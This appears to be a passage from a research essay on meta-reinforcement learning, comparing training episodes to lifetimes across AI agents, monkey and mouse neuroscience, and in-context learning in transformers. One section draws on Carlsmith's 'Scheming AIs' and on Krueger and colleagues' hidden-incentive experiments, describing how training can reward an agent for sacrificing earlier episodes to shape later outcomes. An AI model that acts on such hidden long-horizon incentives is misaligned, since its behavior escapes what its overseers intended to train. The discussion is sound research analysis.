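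Language-model agents, which act by writing text, can also have lifetimes of several episodes. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the environment resets after each episode, but the model keeps the full transcripts of earlier episodes. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent up to three attempts at a game or an online shopping task. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and it could read both the reflection and the transcript on its next attempt.

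Jiang and colleagues set how far the agent's memory extends across attempts separately from how far ahead rewards count. For an action in the first attempt, training counts reward from the second attempt at 0.6 of its value and reward from the third at 0.36. Exploration that loses 1 point in the first attempt and gains 2 more in the second is then worthwhile, since 0.6 × 2 is 1.2. With a factor of 0.4, the gain would count for only 0.8, and exploring would not be worthwhile. With a factor of 0, the agent could still read about its first attempt during the second, but training would give it no reason to use the first attempt to gather information. At the opposite extreme from a factor of 0, *MAGE* (2026) trains an agent on its reward in the final episode of a series, so earlier episodes matter only for what the agent can learn from them.

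Jiang and colleagues' method raised success rates on three tasks by 11 to 19 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning, which treated every attempt as a separate life. Both methods used the same number of attempts and the same games, so variety in the environment cannot explain the difference.

### Training that looks back over only part of an episode

A lifetime can also be shorter in effect than the time between two resets. To teach a network what to remember, training has to trace how activations at one step affect the network's output at later steps. This takes a lot of computer memory in long episodes, so programmers often stop tracing after a fixed number of steps. The network still carries its activations past that cutoff, but training doesn't trace their influence across it.

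Wang and colleagues traced influences through whole episodes in their slot-machine tasks. They could not do so in a task modeled on an experiment with monkeys, where an episode could last 3,600 steps but the tracing covered only 100. In each episode of that task, the network chose up to ten times between two unfamiliar pictures by turning toward one of them. One picture brought a reward and the other a penalty for the whole episode.

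The networks learned the task anyway. The successful ones guessed on the first choice and picked the rewarded picture every time after that. The 100-step cutoff probably did little harm because a competent network made a choice every 20 to 30 steps, so training could still connect the outcome of one choice with the next few. If the choices had been 200 steps apart, training could not have directly reinforced storing an outcome that became useful only at the next choice. An episode of 3,600 steps would then not have worked as one long life for learning, even though nothing wiped the memory.

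The cutoff also affects how often the outer loop updates the weights. Training algorithms of this type usually do so after each stretch they have traced, so a long episode may include dozens of updates. Each update is small, and a network can still learn within the episode. But an animal's genes stay the same for life, so the comparison is then exact only in tests with frozen weights.

### Training that rewards effects on later episodes

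Sometimes training favors behavior whose benefits come only after an episode ends. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move but loses a full point on the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per move, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The learning algorithm credited each move only with its immediate reward, so each move was in effect a separate episode.

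Simple learners almost always ended up defecting, as expected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, many populations learned to cooperate, especially when they were large and the replacements were frequent. A learner that had been cooperating had an advantage when the outer loop compared scores, so the loop copied its weights to other learners.

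This doesn't require an outer loop either. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps a running value for each action, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, even though it gave no explicit weight to future reward. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tended to coincide with the higher payoffs, and the running value for cooperating stayed high.

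Krueger and colleagues mostly removed the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefit of cooperating. This did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of episode, which can differ in length. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit that a designer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess. The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action during which training actively penalizes a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If a training run lasts from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because consequences after July 1 cannot affect any update. It may be much shorter, and finding its length requires examining the training algorithm closely and preferably running an experiment.

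In one of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developers then keep the agent that did best in the last game. Although each game looks like an episode, this selection would favor agents that sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, if that were possible. Carlsmith adds that this kind of outer-loop selection may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent.

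A lifetime in the biological argument needs both a memory that lasts and rewards that depend on using it, so it is not the same as an incentivized episode. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had no memory, and its policy was a single number, the probability of defecting. Rewarding it for effects on later moves gave it a reason to cooperate but did not lengthen the period in which it could learn. Similarly, natural selection can favor parents that leave food for their offspring without lengthening the parents' lives. In practice, a lifetime runs from one memory wipe to the next, or for a shorter period if the tracing or the rewards do not reach that far.

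### The prediction for networks

If a training episode counts as the lifetime, we can predict when training should produce a network that learns in its activations. The right response has to differ between lifetimes and change too quickly for weight updates to keep up. The network also needs a memory and some feedback on its actions, and the lifetime has to be long enough for the network to gain more from knowing the right response than it loses while finding it. If the lifetime is too short, training should produce a fixed response, however varied the environment is.

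The condition about memory rules out many ordinary reinforcement-learning agents. Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which the maze layout stayed the same but the goal moved to a new place each episode. A recurrent network took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 to return to it. A network without memory had equally long episodes and an environment that changed just as much, but it got no faster because it could not carry information from one visit to the next.

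In the slot-machine tasks, a planner would have no advantage over a good trial-and-error learner, so training need not produce one. Planning should help when a lifetime is too short for trial and error but some structure stays the same from one lifetime to the next, so that the weights can store it. In the earlier example, a habit learner needs 5 tries for each of 12 habits, or 60 in all, while a planner needs 2 tries to correct its model. In a lifetime of 40 tries, the habit learner would run out of time, while the planner could choose well for the last 38. In a lifetime of 6,000 tries, planning would save less than 1 percent of them. On this reading, short lifetimes favor planning over habit, provided they leave enough time to correct a model and use it. Experiments would have to test whether networks trained in such conditions really plan.

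## Using prefrontal-cortex models to place the boundary within an animal's life

Neuroscientists also use recurrent networks trained by meta-RL as models of an animal's brain. In these models, the weights represent synapses, the connections between neurons, which change throughout an animal's life. The slow loop that adjusts the weights therefore runs within one lifetime, and an episode corresponds to one of the many tasks the animal faces during it.

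### How dopamine could train the prefrontal cortex to learn

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang and Kurth-Nelson and six colleagues turned meta-RL into a theory of the brain. They started from the standard account of dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release in short bursts. On that account, a burst signals a reward prediction error, which in the simplest case is

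prediction error = reward received − reward expected

If a monkey expects half a drop of juice on average and gets a whole drop, the error is +0.5, and dopamine strengthens the synapses that led to the choice. Repeated many times, this process builds habits.

Two sets of findings fit this account poorly. The first comes from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for decisions. Neurons there track recent choices and rewards and combine them into estimates of what each option is worth, so their activity looks like a complete learning algorithm of its own. The second concerns dopamine itself. In one experiment with monkeys, only one of two targets brought juice, and the targets swapped roles from time to time. Once a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons immediately responded differently to the other target as well. A pure habit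 learner would have had to try the other target before its response to that target changed.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson explain both findings with three assumptions:

1. The prefrontal cortex and the deeper brain regions it forms loops with work as a recurrent network. Its inputs include the animal's last action and the reward that followed.
2. Dopamine slowly adjusts the synapses in this network by ordinary trial-and-error learning.
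3. The animal faces a series of related tasks, not just one.

Under these conditions, they argue, dopamine shapes the synapses until the network's activity carries out a second, faster learning algorithm. Dopamine adjusts the synapses over many tasks, while prefrontal activity does most of the learning within each one. The network also supplies the expectation in the formula above, so the dopamine signal reflects what the network has learned about the current task. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained a network on the two-target task, its prediction errors changed for both targets after a swap, as in the monkeys.

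The theory also fits the known speed of synaptic change. In a supplement, Wang and Kurth-Nelson write that they knew of no evidence that a rise in dopamine lasting less than a minute significantly affects synapses, and that the effects of short bursts can take minutes to build up. An animal that changes its choice a few seconds after a disappointing result would need a faster mechanism.

### What changes when weights represent synapses

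The simulations follow the usual meta-RL procedure. The program would be the same whether its weights represented genes or synapses, so the only difference is what the researchers compare it with.

| Part of training | If an episode is a lifetime | If the network models one animal's brain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Genes | Synapses |
| Updates | Natural selection | Slow learning driven by dopamine |
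| Episode | One life | One task |
| Activations | What an individual learns in its life | What an animal learns about the current task |
| Training run | Many generations | One life, or a long stretch of it |

In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a piece of food. After six trials, he replaced them with two new objects. His published learning curves run to the 312th pair, or 1,872 trials. The rewarded object therefore changed 311 times within a lifetime if the lifetime ends at the monkey's death, but never if each pair counts as a separate lifetime.

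A task is a poor match for a lifetime in the biological argument, because only what is inherited should remain when a lifetime ends. When Harlow ended a task by taking away its two objects, the monkey kept its synapses and, with them, everything it had learned about how such problems work. Its offspring would not have inherited any of that learning.

The prefrontal theory still supports an argument from changing conditions, but with synaptic change rather than selection as the slow process. When conditions change faster than dopamine can retrain the synapses, an animal does better if its neural activity can adjust to them. This argument doesn't need deaths or generations. It predicts the same sort of network as before, but the selection experiments with flies and digital organisms don't directly support it because they tested change across generations, so the evidence has to come from learning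 within a life.

### Simulations of monkeys and people

Wang and Kurth-Nelson opened with the two-armed bandit from their earlier meta-RL work, then simulated six sets of findings from animals and people. The network had only 48 memory units in most of these simulations.

The first was a bandit task for monkeys in which a neglected option slowly improved. Each of two targets had a base probability of reward, *p*₀. If the animal had passed a target over for *n* trials, the probability of a reward there was

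1 − (1 − *p*₀)^(*n* + 1)

With base probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the poorer target's chance of reward rises to 0.41 after four trials in which it isn't chosen, so it is worth choosing occasionally. Monkeys in such tasks divide their choices between the targets roughly in proportion to the rewards each has given. The network did the same when its weights were frozen after about 15,000 training episodes, and it also handled base probabilities that Wang and Kurth-Nelson had left out of its training. Many of its units carried information about the last choice, the last reward and the current value of the options, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex do.

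The second simulation concerned how quickly to learn. In an experiment with people, the reward probabilities of two options held steady for one long period and switched often in another. People learned faster in the volatile period, meaning that each new result shifted their estimates further. Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained a network for 40,000 episodes in which the volatility varied. They then froze its weights and tested it on episodes of 200 trials, 100 stable and 100 in which the probabilities switched every 25 trials. The network learned faster in the volatile half, as people did.

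The learning rate for the weights during training was 0.00005, orders of magnitude lower than the learning rates in the network's behavior. A behavioral learning rate is the fraction of each prediction error that is added to the estimate. At a rate of 0.2, one reward moves an estimate from 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.00005, it would move the estimate to 0.500025, and getting halfway to a new value would take almost 14,000 trials. The comparison is loose, because the training rate sets the size of changes to weights rather than to estimates of reward. But training was still much slower, taking 40,000 episodes, while the trained network adjusted its learning within a single episode.

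About 37 percent of the 48 units tracked whether the current period was volatile. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most closely, the network learned more slowly in the volatile period, so those units helped set the learning rate.

The fifth simulation was Harlow's experiment, with networks choosing between pictures on a simulated screen, as in the earlier meta-RL work. Successful networks again needed only one trial to learn which picture was rewarded, as Harlow's monkeys did after long practice. They did equally well when the unrewarded picture was new on every trial, which suggests that they had learned the rule rather than a shortcut tied to a fixed pair.

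However, the published learning curve averages only the 14 of the 50 networks that reached top performance, so it doesn't show how likely training is to produce a successful network. The other 36 had the same design and trained on the same varied tasks, so these conditions did not guarantee a fast learner. Some of these failures may have had little to do with learning to learn, because the networks also had to make sense of images, keep facing the screen and fix their gaze on a cross before each choice. The successful networks spent much of their early training on these skills.

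### Blocking synaptic change in mice

A simulation can show that the proposed mechanism works, but not that brains use it. Researchers can test the theory by blocking synaptic change in the relevant part of an animal's prefrontal cortex. If the theory is right, this should hinder an animal that is still learning how to learn a task, but not an expert animal's learning from one trial to the next. Blocking neural activity there should affect the expert too.

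*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick et al., 2023) tested this in mice. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Each mouse chose between a left and a right spout that delivered water with different probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.1. The probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose a spout, so they were learning on two timescales, from trial to trial within a session and from session to session.

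To block synaptic change, Hattori and colleagues gave neurons in this area a light-sensitive protein that inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme required for synapses to strengthen. They shone light on the neurons for three seconds after every choice, which prevented new strengthening but left existing connections intact.

In the first experiment, five mice received this treatment through 30 training sessions, and five others received the light without the inhibitor. The treated mice learned to use their reward history more slowly, and their way of using it took longer to settle. In the second experiment, five mice first became experts without interference. Hattori and colleagues then blocked synaptic change in every other session and detected no effect on how the mice chose.

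In a third experiment, the researchers silenced the area before the choice in about 13 percent of trials. On those trials, expert mice largely stopped using their reward history and relied instead on a preference for one side. They mostly recovered on the following trials.

These results fit the theory well. The slow loop depended on synaptic change, the fast loop depended on activity, and both ran in the same area within one life. However, the groups were small. The treatment also delayed learning without preventing it, so other kinds of synaptic change or other brain areas must also contribute. Hattori and colleagues note that the inhibitor leaves some short-term changes at synapses untouched, and these could contribute to the experts' learning. Silencing an area shows only that behavior depends on it, so the values could be stored elsewhere and pass through the orbitofrontal cortex on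 the way to a choice.

The computer model used by Hattori and colleagues raises a further problem, because its division between slow weights and fast activity is partly the researchers' own design. They trained networks on the same task but kept the weights fixed during each 500-trial session and updated them only between sessions, whereas a mouse's synapses also change during a session. They explain that if the weights changed after every trial, the networks would learn from trial to trial through those changes, as standard reinforcement-learning programs do.

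### Learning that moves from synapses to activity

In a more recent study, *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) drop this restriction. They trained mice to associate odors with water. In the stable task, the same odor always came before water. In the dynamic task, the odor that came before water switched between the two odors in the middle of every session. The mice licked in anticipation of water, so their licking showed what they had learned.

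Mice with long experience of swaps adapted much faster than mice that were learning the odors or meeting a swap for the first time. Lee and colleagues measured this with a time constant, roughly the number of trials it takes to complete two-thirds of a change. The time constant fell from 80.5 trials to 2.4 for an odor that began to predict water, and from 52.3 to 8.1 for one that stopped predicting it.

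The mice that learned faster also forgot faster. Mice from the stable task still knew which odor meant water after an eight-day break, while mice from the dynamic task were back at chance after one day, and even after a 300-second pause within a session. Remembering would have helped them, because each session began with the pairing that had ended the previous one. One would expect this if the slow learners stored the pairing in synapses and the fast learners held it in neural activity.

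Lee and colleagues then injected a drug that blocks CaMKII into part of the amygdala, a deep brain region involved in learning about rewards and threats. The drug impaired mice on the first day of the stable task but not experts in the dynamic task. Silencing the region's activity impaired both groups, so the experts still relied on the region even though they no longer needed new synaptic change there. Synapses elsewhere might still have been changing and acting through the amygdala. The amygdala is also outside the prefrontal cortex, so the result supports a division between synapses and activity more than a special role for prefrontal circuits.

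The accompanying model matters most for the comparison with training. Lee and colleagues updated its weights at every time step of training. In the dynamic task, its learning shifted abruptly from slow to fast. After training, they set the learning rate for the weights to zero. Networks from the stable task could no longer learn new values, but networks from the dynamic task still could. Repeated swaps in the dynamic task had moved learning from the weights into the activations, even though the weights were never frozen during training.

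Many outer-loop updates within one task alone do not prevent a network from learning to use its activations. The number of updates matters less than how far they can shift the network's behavior before conditions change again.

*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) followed the slow loop while rats learned a rule. Four rats looked for food in a maze with three patches, each with two feeding ports. Each visit to a port cut its chance of giving food next time by 80 percent, for example from 0.8 to 0.16, and the chance recovered only after the rat went to another patch. The ports' starting probabilities differed from session to session, but the rule stayed the same.

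At first the rats stayed in a patch until the rewards ran out. By days five to seven, they often left just after a reward, visited a poorer patch briefly and returned to the better one. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex changed over the same days. Sun and colleagues used this activity to estimate how valuable leaving the current patch seemed to the rat. Early on, a reward lowered this value, but later the value rose even after a reward, as it should if the patch is about to run out. In three of the four rats, arriving in a new patch also came to reset the value more strongly, before the rat knew whether it would get food there.

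The rats thus changed how they used their rewards over the week, within a single generation. Sun and colleagues' recordings show that prefrontal activity reorganized over several days, but they did not examine synapses, so the cause of the reorganization is unknown from this study.

### Three nested loops

These animals were learning on two timescales, and evolution had already shaped how they learned. In a review, Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, arranges the three processes as nested loops:

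- Evolution works across generations and captures what hardly ever changes, such as basic physics and the elements of movement.
- Learning over a lifetime captures the general structure of kinds of tasks, such as how to find one's way around a city.
- Learning within a task captures the particulars, such as where a certain restaurant is in a new city.

Each loop speeds up the one inside it. Wang's example is place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. An animal is born with the tendency to form them but has to learn which cell goes with which spot, because that depends on its surroundings. Wang also describes the Baldwin effect, in which animals that learn quickly leave more offspring, so selection comes to favor the genes behind their quick learning.

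In the biological argument, a lifetime is one pass through the middle loop. It begins with what evolution has supplied and ends when everything the animal has learned is lost. Wang places Harlow's experiment within a single lifetime, so each pair of objects is one pass through the innermost loop.

Meta-RL has only two loops, so it has to merge or leave out one of three processes: evolution, learning over a lifetime and learning within a task. If an episode is a life, the inner loop has to cover everything an animal learns, from the general structure of tasks to the location of one restaurant. If an episode is a task, the outer loop covers learning over a lifetime, and evolution is either missing or part of the same loop. Wang notes that networks usually start from random weights with very weak built-in tendencies, whereas animals are born with a great deal in place. This is a reason to think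 the outer loop includes evolution, since training has to supply both what a monkey inherits and what it learns before it meets a new task.

The Harlow simulation fits this reading. Successful networks typically took about 3,400 episodes to do better than chance and about 4,900 more to reach their best performance, whereas Harlow's curves end after 312 pairs of objects. His monkeys could already see, reach for things and tell objects apart, and they had some experience of looking for food. That may explain much of the difference, although brains may also learn more from each trial than gradient descent does.

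If training combines evolution with lifetime learning, no point within a training run corresponds to birth, because the same rule changes the same weights throughout. This is true even if the early updates produce what the monkey inherited through evolution and the later ones produce what it learned during its life.

### How much of learning to learn is inherited

In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) propose meta-learning as a general way to model the human mind, with the inner loop standing for the learning they want to explain. The term "outer loop" does not specify whether that loop runs over evolutionary time or an individual's development. They ask how much meta-learning depends on each, but do not pursue the question.

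Evolution may favor learning to learn because an animal in variable surroundings cannot know in advance what it will have to learn, so it benefits from being able to improve how it learns. Brains are also limited in size, time and energy, which favors learning procedures that are no more complex than necessary. In stable surroundings with a fixed set of challenges, a ready-made learning procedure would use fewer resources. This applies the earlier argument from changing environments to learning to learn instead of planning, and so far it is more a plausibility argument than a tested result.

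The mouse experiments show that an animal's ability to learn develops partly during its life. Mice trained on the stable task ended up learning at a different speed and by different means from mice trained on the dynamic task. In Hattori and colleagues' mice, blocking synaptic change during training slowed improvement. But the mice in both studies could already remember a recent reward and act on it before training began. The experiments therefore measured what experience added but could not show how much evolution had contributed.

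Selection alone can also produce the ability to learn, at least in simple cases. In experiments by Pontes and colleagues, some digital organisms evolved the ability to relearn signals any number of times, although they had no slow learning process within their lives that could have produced it.

### Why a good fit does not identify the outer loop

Binz and colleagues build on a result that explains why behavior alone often cannot answer the question. A network trained to predict well across many related problems learns to approximate Bayesian inference, the best way to combine earlier knowledge with new evidence. The best prediction depends on which problems occur and how often, not on the process that found it.

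Their running example is a biologist who is estimating the size of a newly discovered insect. Suppose the average lengths of insect species are spread around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around the average of their species with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The biologist has seen three insects, 16, 12 and 15 cm long. Bayesian inference weights each number by one over its variance, which gives

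(10/9 + 16/4 + 12/4 + 15/4) / (1/9 + 3/4) ≈ 13.8 cm

The best prediction for the next insect's length would be about 13.8 cm, whether it came from an animal that had evolved among such insects, an animal that had learned about them during its own life, or a network trained by gradient descent. If all three had reached the best solution, no test of their predictions could tell them apart.

Binz and colleagues point out that training doesn't guarantee the best solution, so mistakes could carry information about the process that produced them. Unlike the mice, for instance, Hattori and colleagues' networks learned that an unclaimed reward stayed available at a spout, and alternated their choices to exploit this. But this kind of mismatch could come from the network's design as easily as from the wrong outer loop.

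The volatility simulation has the same gap. Wang and Kurth-Nelson used the 40,000 training episodes to represent people's experience of changing conditions before they came to the laboratory, but nobody recorded that experience. The trained network would have matched people's behavior equally well if they had instead inherited a tendency to learn faster when conditions are volatile.

Behavioral data may not be enough to identify even the inner loop. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) reports that mice's choices in a task with reversals could not be used to distinguish between purely Bayesian models, mixed models and complex reinforcement-learning models. Dopamine measurements favored the models that infer which condition currently holds.

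Interfering with the brain, too, can fail to show whether synaptic change or neural activity caused a change in behavior. In one experiment, rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and a lever that sometimes gave a large one. When researchers blocked dopamine just as the large reward arrived, the rats came to choose that lever less often. The standard explanation is that the block changed the rats' synapses. But Wang and Kurth-Nelson got the same shift in a network with frozen weights by altering the prediction error it received as an input. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment has to block synaptic change and activity separately, as the mouse studies did.

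Separating inheritance from experience would take a different kind of experiment. Researchers could raise genetically similar animals in stable or changing conditions from birth and then compare how they learn a new task. They could also breed populations in each condition for many generations, raise all the offspring alike, and make the same comparison. A difference between the groups would point to development in the first experiment and to evolution in the second.

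The developers of an artificial network know that gradient descent set its weights, but it is still unclear which process in animals gradient descent resembles. The prefrontal models are good evidence that slow changes to a network, over many related tasks, can produce fast learning in its activity. Anyone who cites them to support the argument from natural selection still has to show that those slow changes correspond to selection rather than to learning within a life.

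## Counting a context window as the lifetime

A context resembles a life because the weights carry over to the next context, but what the model picked up in the previous one, such as a character's name or the format of a table, does not. *Nested Learning* (2025) counts even methods that adjust some parameters during reading as in-context learning, because what they acquire does not outlast the context.

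*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how neural networks combine concepts, connects this to the argument about planners by equating learning in the activations with mesa-optimization. This is a looser use of the term than Hubinger and colleagues', since a network can learn from its context without searching through options. The review also notes that a problem can be new to the inner loop but not to the outer loop. Similarly, a forest can be new to a young bird whose ancestors lived in forests.

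### What in the data favors learning from context

Most experiments on this candidate use small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes each position in a sequence using information from the positions before it.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character to label. Because each character kept its label throughout training, a network could memorize the label. It could also copy the label from the sequence if the ninth character had already appeared there. To distinguish memorizing from copying, the researchers tested the networks on unfamiliar characters with arbitrary labels, which only the context could supply.

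The networks learned from context when characters appeared in bursts, several times in one sequence and then rarely, and when there were many different characters. This ability was stronger when a character's label varied between sequences but stayed the same within each one, as in Stephens's model. When a few characters were common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural language, a single network could memorize the common ones and still learn unfamiliar ones from context. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn from context on these data, although they do in meta-RL, where the task changes every time.

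In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks for up to 50 million updates, about 100 times as long. Learning from context appeared and then faded, even though the context always contained the answer. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and the networks relied more and more on memorized labels. A larger set of characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* offers a partial explanation. As training goes on, the network eventually sees even rare characters often enough to store their labels in the weights.

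If each sequence is a life, these labels stayed the same from one life to the next, like berries that are nourishing in every generation. The fading of in-context learning therefore fits the comparison with evolution.

### Changing conditions between prompts

Ku and colleagues tested the comparison more directly by controlling how fast conditions changed from one update to the next. Their example of plasticity is the water flea, which grows a helmet and a tail spine when it detects chemicals from predators and a plain body when it doesn't. They compare this with learning from the prompt, the input the model receives before it answers. In genetic assimilation, selection turns a plastic response into a permanent trait. Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which gave some of them wings without cross-veins. He bred from those flies until he had a line that developed such wings without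 the heat. The counterpart in a model is an answer that it first takes from the prompt and later stores in its weights.

One task was to predict points on a sine wave. The prompt gave ten points on the wave *A* sin(*x* + φ), and the network had to predict the height at another value of *x*. Ku and colleagues made the prompt less reliable by adding random noise to the ten heights. They controlled the stability of the wave's amplitude *A* and phase φ with a number α between 0 and 1:

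new value = α × old value + (1 − α) × random draw

With α at 0, every update brought an unrelated wave. With α at 1, the wave never changed.

The other task used 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and then a third image, whose label the network had to predict. One of the two characters always matched the third image, so the network could copy its label. The labels in the prompt were correct with a probability between 0.5 and 1, and at 0.5 they were useless. After each update, each hidden label flipped with probability (1 − α)/2.

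The networks were transformers with 4 layers. Each training run had 50,000 updates, and each update used 128 prompts that shared the same wave or hidden labels. Only the answer to the final question counted toward the loss. The study covered 273 combinations of settings, with three training runs for each.

To find out what a network relied on, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts from an unrelated task, so that the prompt and the weights implied different answers. They then calculated

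preference = error against the weights' answer / (error against the prompt's answer + error against the weights' answer)

Here "the weights' answer" is the correct answer under current training conditions. If a network's error is 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the weights' answer, its preference score is 0.9. A score near 1 means the network follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means it ignores the prompt.

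By the end of training, networks trained in stable conditions mostly relied on their weights, while networks trained in volatile conditions relied on the prompt if it was reliable. In the character task, the prompt's reliability was the main influence at every α below 0.95. This may be because each character comes up about once every 13 updates, if the questions are spread evenly over the characters.

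| Stability (α) | Average time until a label flips | Questions about that character in this time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 updates | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 20 updates | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 40 updates | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 200 updates | 16 |
| 0.999 | 2,000 updates | 158 |
| 1 | never | about 3,900 in the whole run |

At 0.95, the weights get about three chances to learn a label before it flips. A network could hardly memorize labels at that rate, even with thousands of updates in total.

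The sine waves are weaker evidence about the speed of change, because α also affects how much the waves differ. Averaging old values with new draws pulls the amplitude and phase toward the middle of their ranges. In the long run, their standard deviations are √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) times as large as at α = 0, a factor of one third when α = 0.8. A single average wave stored in the weights therefore fits better as α rises, whatever the speed of change. The hidden labels avoid this problem because each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at any α below 1.

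### The order in which the strategies appear

The two tasks also differed in which strategy came first. When the characters' labels never changed, networks first copied from the prompt and gradually came to rely on their weights instead, as in genetic assimilation. With sine waves at α = 0.8, they first stored an approximate wave in their weights and later learned to use the prompt.

Ku and colleagues attribute this to how hard each strategy is to learn, which they measured as the total loss a network accumulates during training in conditions that strongly favor that strategy. Copying a label is easy for a transformer, while memorizing 1,623 labels takes many examples. With sine waves, storing one wave is easy, but fitting a new curve to ten points requires a complicated computation. In both tasks, the easier strategy appeared first.

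They then varied how hard the characters were to memorize to see whether the order would change. With stable labels (α = 0.999) and prompts that were 95 percent correct, networks with 1,623 characters relied on the prompt throughout. Networks with only 100 characters relied on their weights at first and on the prompt later. A network's early behavior may therefore reflect what was easy to learn rather than what its environment favors.

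When the hidden labels never changed and the prompt was always correct, networks kept using the prompt until the end of training. This differs from biology, where an animal in such stable surroundings should lose its plasticity because plasticity takes resources to maintain. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer needs almost no resources to maintain in-context learning, or that memorizing the labels takes too many to be worthwhile.

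The scoring probably contributes too. In the example with berries and roots, the learner's first choice was a guess, so it lost half a meal on average. These networks saw the correct label before they had to answer, and nothing they did with the examples in the prompt counted toward the loss. Learning therefore carried no penalty for early mistakes, and memorizing could not do better than copying. A test that scored every answer, including the first, would be closer to an animal's life.

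These experiments support the comparison for environments that change between lives. They do not test change within a life, because the wave and the labels stayed fixed throughout each prompt. The networks also took no actions with later consequences, so they had nothing to plan. Ku and colleagues limit their claim to the statistics of the environment and do not suggest that transformers and organisms adapt by similar mechanisms.

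### Whether learning from context lasts

Later work examined training that alternates between a fixed number of tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared trained transformers with two ideal predictors that both use the context. The "memorizing" predictor is limited to the tasks from training and uses the context to identify the current one, while the "generalizing" predictor allows for any task of the same type.

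One of their settings involves drawing colored balls from urns. Suppose a network trained on three urns, with 10, 50 and 90 percent red balls, now gets a new one with 70 percent red. After 100 draws, 70 of them red, the generalizing predictor estimates the chance of another red ball at 71/102, or about 70 percent. The memorizing predictor puts nearly all its probability on the 50 percent urn, and more with further draws, so it predicts about 50 percent. If the urn is one of the original three, however, the memorizing predictor needs fewer draws to get close to the right answer.

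The water flea resembles the memorizing predictor because it inherits two body forms and a cue selects between them. The distinction matters for the argument about planners because a network can respond well to its context without being able to learn anything new, so evidence that a model adapts to familiar conditions does not show that it would adapt to unfamiliar ones.

With a moderate number of tasks, networks first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing gives a lower training loss but takes a more complex solution, and networks tend to learn simple solutions first. In their theory, the switch comes after

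*N*\* = (*C* / (*g* × *D*))^(1/(1 − *a*))

updates. *C* is the penalty for the extra complexity of memorizing, *D* is its average advantage in loss, and *g* and *a* are constants that describe how the network learns. If *a* were 0.5, halving the advantage would make the switch take four times as long. With three fitted constants per setting, the theory closely matched the networks' predictions, explaining 97 percent of the variance in one task. It also correctly predicted that the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks.

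In-context learning does not always give way to pure memorization. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that networks ended up with a hybrid strategy, in which they remembered which label belonged to a character but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. The hybrid reused part of the mechanism for in-context learning. When the researchers used the same image in the context and in the question, the hybrid lost its advantage and in-context learning persisted.

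Researchers disagree about whether enough variety in the training tasks can make general in-context learning permanent. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences from a fixed number of random processes. With few processes, the networks memorized them. With more, they generalized for a while before memorizing. Memorization took much longer as the number of processes approached a second threshold, and Gibson and colleagues infer that above it a network generalizes indefinitely because it cannot store and retrieve so many processes. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) analyze a mathematical model of a simpler kind of learner. In this model, the general solution is approximately a partly learned version of the memorized one, and the learner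 always memorizes given enough data. They also delayed memorization in transformers by changing the statistical pattern of the tasks, without adding more tasks. Counting the different "lives" in a training set may therefore not be enough to predict how long general in-context learning will last.

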